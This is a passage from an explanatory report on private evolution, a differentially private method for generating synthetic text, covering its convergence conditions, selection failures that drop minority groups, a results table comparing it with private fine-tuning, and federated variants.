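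McMillan, Talwar and Zhou (2026) make this condition precise in *Understanding Private Evolution as Learning-Augmented Clustering*. Private evolution makes progress if the variations of a candidate are reasonably likely to move towards the private data, and can get stuck otherwise. When the condition holds, the amount of data needed depends on how many directions the variations can take, which was about 15 for typical text generators, rather than on the hundreds of dimensions of the embedding. *Private Evolution Converges* (2025) also offers a theoretical explanation for private evolution's sensitivity to the starting texts.

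Even with a capable model, selecting candidates by votes can lose whole groups of texts. Suppose 70% of the private texts are of one kind and 30% of another, and the server keeps three candidates, two of the common kind and one of the other. It makes two variations of each. If the votes within each kind split evenly, the four common variations get 17.5% each and the other two get 15% each. If the server then keeps the top three, only the common kind is left, even without noise, and the server may never recover the other. McMillan and colleagues propose a selection rule that considers the distances between candidates and keeps some near every large group. In their tests, it matched Aug-PE overall and missed fewer kinds of text when ε was large.

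No differentially private rule can reliably represent very small groups, because an output that reliably reflected a group of one or two would violate differential privacy. The new rule's guarantee requires a group's size to grow roughly with the square root of the number of private texts.

Using private text only for selection also limits how much a model can learn from it. Tan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Privacy-Preserving Text Data via Finetuning without Finetuning Billion-Scale LLMs*, tested this on medical abstracts stored in one place. They measured the next-word accuracy of a small model trained on the synthetic text:

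| Source of the synthetic text | No DP | ε = 4 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aug-PE with GPT-3.5 | 32.7% | 32.5% | 32.4% |
| GPT-2 Small, fine-tuned on the abstracts | 41.6% | 37.4% | 29.3% |
| Tan and colleagues' method | 44.6% | 38.1% | 36.7% |

Noise barely reduced Aug-PE's performance, but even without noise it did much worse than a far smaller model trained on the abstracts. At ε = 1, however, Aug-PE did better than ordinary private fine-tuning. Tan and colleagues outperformed both methods by first training a small generator on public text to write about given keywords, then fine-tuning it privately and using noisy counts of the abstracts' topics to decide what it should write.

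Wang and colleagues combine training and voting in a federation. Clients with enough computing power fine-tune the generator with DP to match how the private texts are written. The remaining clients vote on its output, so their texts also influence the result. For ten hospitals, voting would start from a model already trained on their abbreviations, but the fine-tuning would again require weight updates and the noise needed to protect them.
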